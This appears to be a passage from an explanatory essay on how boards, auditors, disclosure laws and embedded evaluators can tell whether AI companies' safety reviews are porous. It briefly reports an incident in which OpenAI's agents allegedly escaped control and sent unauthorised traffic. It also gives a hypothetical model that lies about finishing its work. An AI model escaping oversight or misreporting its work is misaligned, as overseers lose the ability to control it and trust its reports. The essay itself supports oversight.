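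Outsiders can compare successive versions of a safety framework with the dates of rivals' launches. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that they can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment unless the company publishes a log of its changes and reasons. Companies also tend to launch at similar times, so some revisions will follow a rival's launch by coincidence. A fairer test is whether revisions made just after rivals' launches loosen the rules more often than revisions made in quiet months. McNicol compared tight and loose budgets in the same way.

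### Twenty approvals in a row

Suppose a company's reviewers have approved 20 releases in a row without changing any of them, and a director wants to know how worried to be. Suppose also that a sound review would change one proposal in ten, and a porous review one in a hundred. The chance of 20 straight approvals is then

*sound review: 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%*

*porous review: 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%*

If the director began by thinking that the review was equally likely to be sound or porous, the chance that it is porous is now

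*0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.12) ≈ 87%*

A director who trusted the reviewers more at the start, and put the chance that the review was porous at 20%, should now put it at about 63%.

These figures depend heavily on a guess that a sound review would change one proposal in ten. They also depend on all 20 releases being equally likely to need changes. If 15 were minor updates that no reviewer would have changed, only the other five count as evidence, and the director who started from even odds should be about 62% confident that the review is porous.

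Good teams can weaken the inference much further. Suppose staff at the sound company know what their reviewers will reject, and fix four out of five flawed proposals before submitting them. The reviewers then change only two proposals in a hundred. The chance of 20 straight approvals rises to 67%, so seeing them raises the director's belief that the review is porous only from 50% to 55%. If the teams fix nine out of ten, the sound review changes one proposal in a hundred, just like the porous one, and the 20 approvals are no evidence either way.

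Early drafts would help separate the two cases. The sound company's drafts should contain claims and plans that the team later dropped because it expected the reviewers to object, while the porous company's drafts would probably contain much the same claims as its final proposals. Interviews could also help, because staff who fear their reviewers can usually say what they took out.

The director could also pay outsiders to re-examine all 20 approvals. If ten in every hundred proposals at the porous company are flawed and its reviewers catch one of those ten, about 9% of approved proposals are flawed. The chance that at least one of the 20 is flawed is then about 85%. If skilled outsiders look hard and find nothing, the director's estimate of the probability that the review is porous should fall from 55% to roughly 15%.

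An easier method is to plant flaws in proposals and see whether the reviewers catch them. Suppose sound reviewers catch 80% of planted flaws and porous reviewers catch 20%. With five planted flaws, porous reviewers have about a 74% chance of catching one or none, while sound reviewers have less than a 1% chance. The director can therefore learn more from five planted flaws than from 20 real approvals. But no revenue depends on a fake proposal, so if executives know about the exercise, it tests the reviewers' skill but not whether anyone would listen to them when a launch was at stake.

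### What "Who Can Say No?" asks companies to publish

A director can order these checks, but the public can't. In *Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues want every company that builds or uses advanced AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Which person in the organisation has the power to refuse, and who is accountable for an approval?
2. Which outsiders examine the decision, and what power do they have if they object?
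3. What will the organisation do if AI develops new AI more quickly than people can review it?

The researchers expect companies to respond with warm statements of support, so they set conditions for an answer. It has to name a person, give the date the arrangement took effect, and include a number that someone else can measure. It also has to describe a stop that somebody has used, or has tested in front of independent observers. If a company has neither used a stop nor tested one this way, the researchers would rather it say so than describe a process.

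OpenAI could already answer part of the first question, because its framework makes the chief executive or a designee responsible for release decisions. It would still have to publish a number, such as how many of those decisions changed after someone challenged them.

Naming a single decision owner can backfire. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that people with too much personal exposure will choose whatever is easiest to defend. An executive in that position might become more cautious about a launch, or might just collect more reassuring paperwork. A company can also add objections to the record after the decision, which makes it look as though those objections could have changed the outcome.

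The tested stop is the hardest condition to fake. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. An AI company could hold a drill in which the named person orders a halt and observers time the model's shutdown. That would show that the company can shut a model down, but not that anyone would order it to when doing so meant losing a launch.

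The researchers eventually want an outside supervisor to have the power, under a contract with the company, to stop certain actions. All participating companies would contribute to a fund that pays the supervisor, so no single company could end the salary after a disagreement. The researchers admit that a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work to another country, and that only a law would bind unwilling companies.

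For the third question, they propose publishing two durations. The first is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is the time an independent team with full access takes to finish a review whose scope was fixed in advance. Suppose each new model takes three months to build and four months to check, and one team checks them in turn. The team falls another month behind with every model, and the company is soon training new models before anyone has understood the problems in the old ones. The researchers call this backlog "review debt".

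The Hugging Face attack shows why such delays matter. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from its agents in May 2026 but did not understand the traffic's wider significance until an audit in July. A published record of how long checks were taking might not have shortened that delay, but it could have shown the board how far behind they were.

Companies can manipulate both clocks by starting the building clock late or defining the review so narrowly that it finishes on time. Neither number measures safety, because a long review can be a bad one and better tools may make a shorter review adequate. The researchers accept this and want each company to commit in advance to what reviewers must finish before the next model goes ahead. A company that breaks this commitment has to explain why, which is more useful than knowing that a review took 40 days.

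The evidence behind the proposals is thin. The paper lists fifty older mechanisms, from quarantine to the football referee, but the researchers chose the examples themselves and concede that these are "principles, not proof". Three of them disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review. Still, a company could publish its answers without revealing anything about how its models work, so it is hard to see a good reason for refusing.

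### Giving the job to internal auditors

The people who run the review are badly placed to judge it, so someone else should collect these measurements. Companies in other industries often give this work to internal audit, a team that checks whether the company's risk management works and reports directly to the board. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that AI companies should do the same. The auditors tell the board how far to trust executives' reports on the size of the risks.

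OpenAI's directors needed this kind of help in 2022, when Altman gave them a wrong account of what the safety board had approved. An auditor with access to the board's records could have corrected the mistake within a day. Schuett also wants auditors to sit in on discussions of test results and check whether teams follow the intent of the safety framework or only its formal requirements. Staff who do not trust their managers could take their concerns to the auditors.

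*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance, which includes release decisions and the power to override them. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they go out of date quickly and need scarce specialists. Governance audits cost less and stay valid for longer because a company's decision rules change more slowly than its models. They are also the most likely to reveal porosity. However, Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so three more could launch before an annual audit.

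Schuett acknowledges that internal audit has drawbacks. Schuett thinks auditors might have found flaws in OpenAI's assessment of GPT-4 and delayed the release by weeks or months. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent. Few people understand both auditing and AI, so a team of accountants could confirm that every form was signed without noticing that the testers had given the model too few attempts at a hacking task.

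Studies in other industries link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may be more likely to pay for good auditors. There is no comparable evidence from AI companies, and most of their frameworks do not commit them to internal audit. The case for trying it is still good, mainly because the board otherwise depends on the executives it is supposed to supervise.

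### What disclosure laws have revealed so far

Outsiders can apply only a few of the eight measures using system cards. They can compare a card's claims with later incidents and check whether the card came out before the launch or three weeks after it. The cards don't show which objections the approver rejected or which claims reviewers removed.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires some disclosure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that developers of the largest models must publish a summary of a new model's features and risks before deploying it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Every three months, large developers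 also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

SB 53's ban on misleading statements, which ought to be the law's most useful part for catching a porous review, can miss a team that is far too optimistic but says nothing a court would call false. The law also does not require an outside audit, which might expose such optimism. An earlier California bill contained a section on third-party audits, but lawmakers left it out of SB 53, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports.

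A company could also have a serious near miss, the kind of event that best reveals a weak review, without having to report it. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model generally counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, or if the harm is catastrophic. The state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

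In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging a public nuisance and a violation of the state's unfair competition law. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that the attorney general also says OpenAI failed to provide detailed information on dozens of other incidents. These are still allegations, but if the case continues, the state's lawyers can demand internal documents. Murati's testimony in Musk's lawsuit suggests that they could learn more about OpenAI's reviews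 this way than from its system cards.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's (2026) report on SB 53, says the law lets companies design their own safeguards and lets the government check their claims. It recommends that California strengthen its capacity to assess models and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. OpenAI has also asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

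Other laws have revealed less so far. New York's RAISE Act, passed in 2025, also covers safety frameworks and incident reporting, but is not due to take effect until January 2027. In 2026, Illinois passed the first US law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). This requirement could eventually help more than another disclosure rule, because an auditor can ask for evidence that a company would never publish.

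In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The Act's duties for these companies have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. As Gomez and colleagues explain, signatories must also make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management works, and give the board the results. This comes close to requiring internal audit, although each company can decide who does the work. The public will learn little from it directly, but directors will find it harder to claim they were not informed.

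### What staff can report

Regulators could learn more from a tester who knows how a team selected its evidence than from any of these documents. SB 53 protects employees who report violations of the law, including misleading statements about catastrophic risk and failures to follow the safety framework. If a catastrophic danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents when they report it.

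Large developers must give this narrower group an anonymous internal channel for complaints, send monthly updates to employees who use it, and give the board a quarterly summary of the complaints and the company's responses. A director could compare those complaints with the review files. If several people complained about a model whose file contains no objections, the review probably has a problem.

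The protection has large gaps. It leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to attack their safeguards, and outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. So a tester at the imagined company who reported that the model lies about finishing its work might struggle to show that the law applied. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, about what Anthropic took in every ten seconds on average in the first half of 2026, though an employee can also sue for damages. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection.

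A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a review is sound. It may just mean that staff have read the law carefully.

### Outsiders with desks inside the company

The US government can test some models before launch, as it did with Fable 5. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have also signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Officials can learn about a model's abilities and safeguards by testing it, but they can't learn whether executives listened to their own reviewers.

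In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic delivered the first part of its promise on October 15. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments the following month, with staff from four organisations.

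METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, so these terms could have been more restrictive. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, needs the company's permission to publish.

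METR's staff are probably the outsiders best placed to use the eight measures. Anthropic's employees can share information with them much as they would with a colleague, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR's staff could therefore ask testers which arguments they lost, and compare early drafts of a Risk Report with the published version. But customer data, details of how the models are built, and legally privileged information are off limits. A company that involved its lawyers in every argument about a release might be able to withhold much of the argument as privileged, though nobody has accused Anthropic of doing this.

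Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that bank supervisors don't depend on the bank for their pay, can escalate from a question to an order, and can ultimately block a bank's actions. METR can publish criticism but can't delay a launch, and the company chose METR as its evaluator. The right to publish still matters when a company has just sold shares to the public and investors will read the criticism.

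By early December METR had been inside Anthropic for about seven weeks, too short a time to judge the arrangement. Its reports will be most useful if they describe particular disagreements and what Anthropic did about them. If the first few reports contain no disagreements, readers will be in much the same position as the director with 20 straight approvals.
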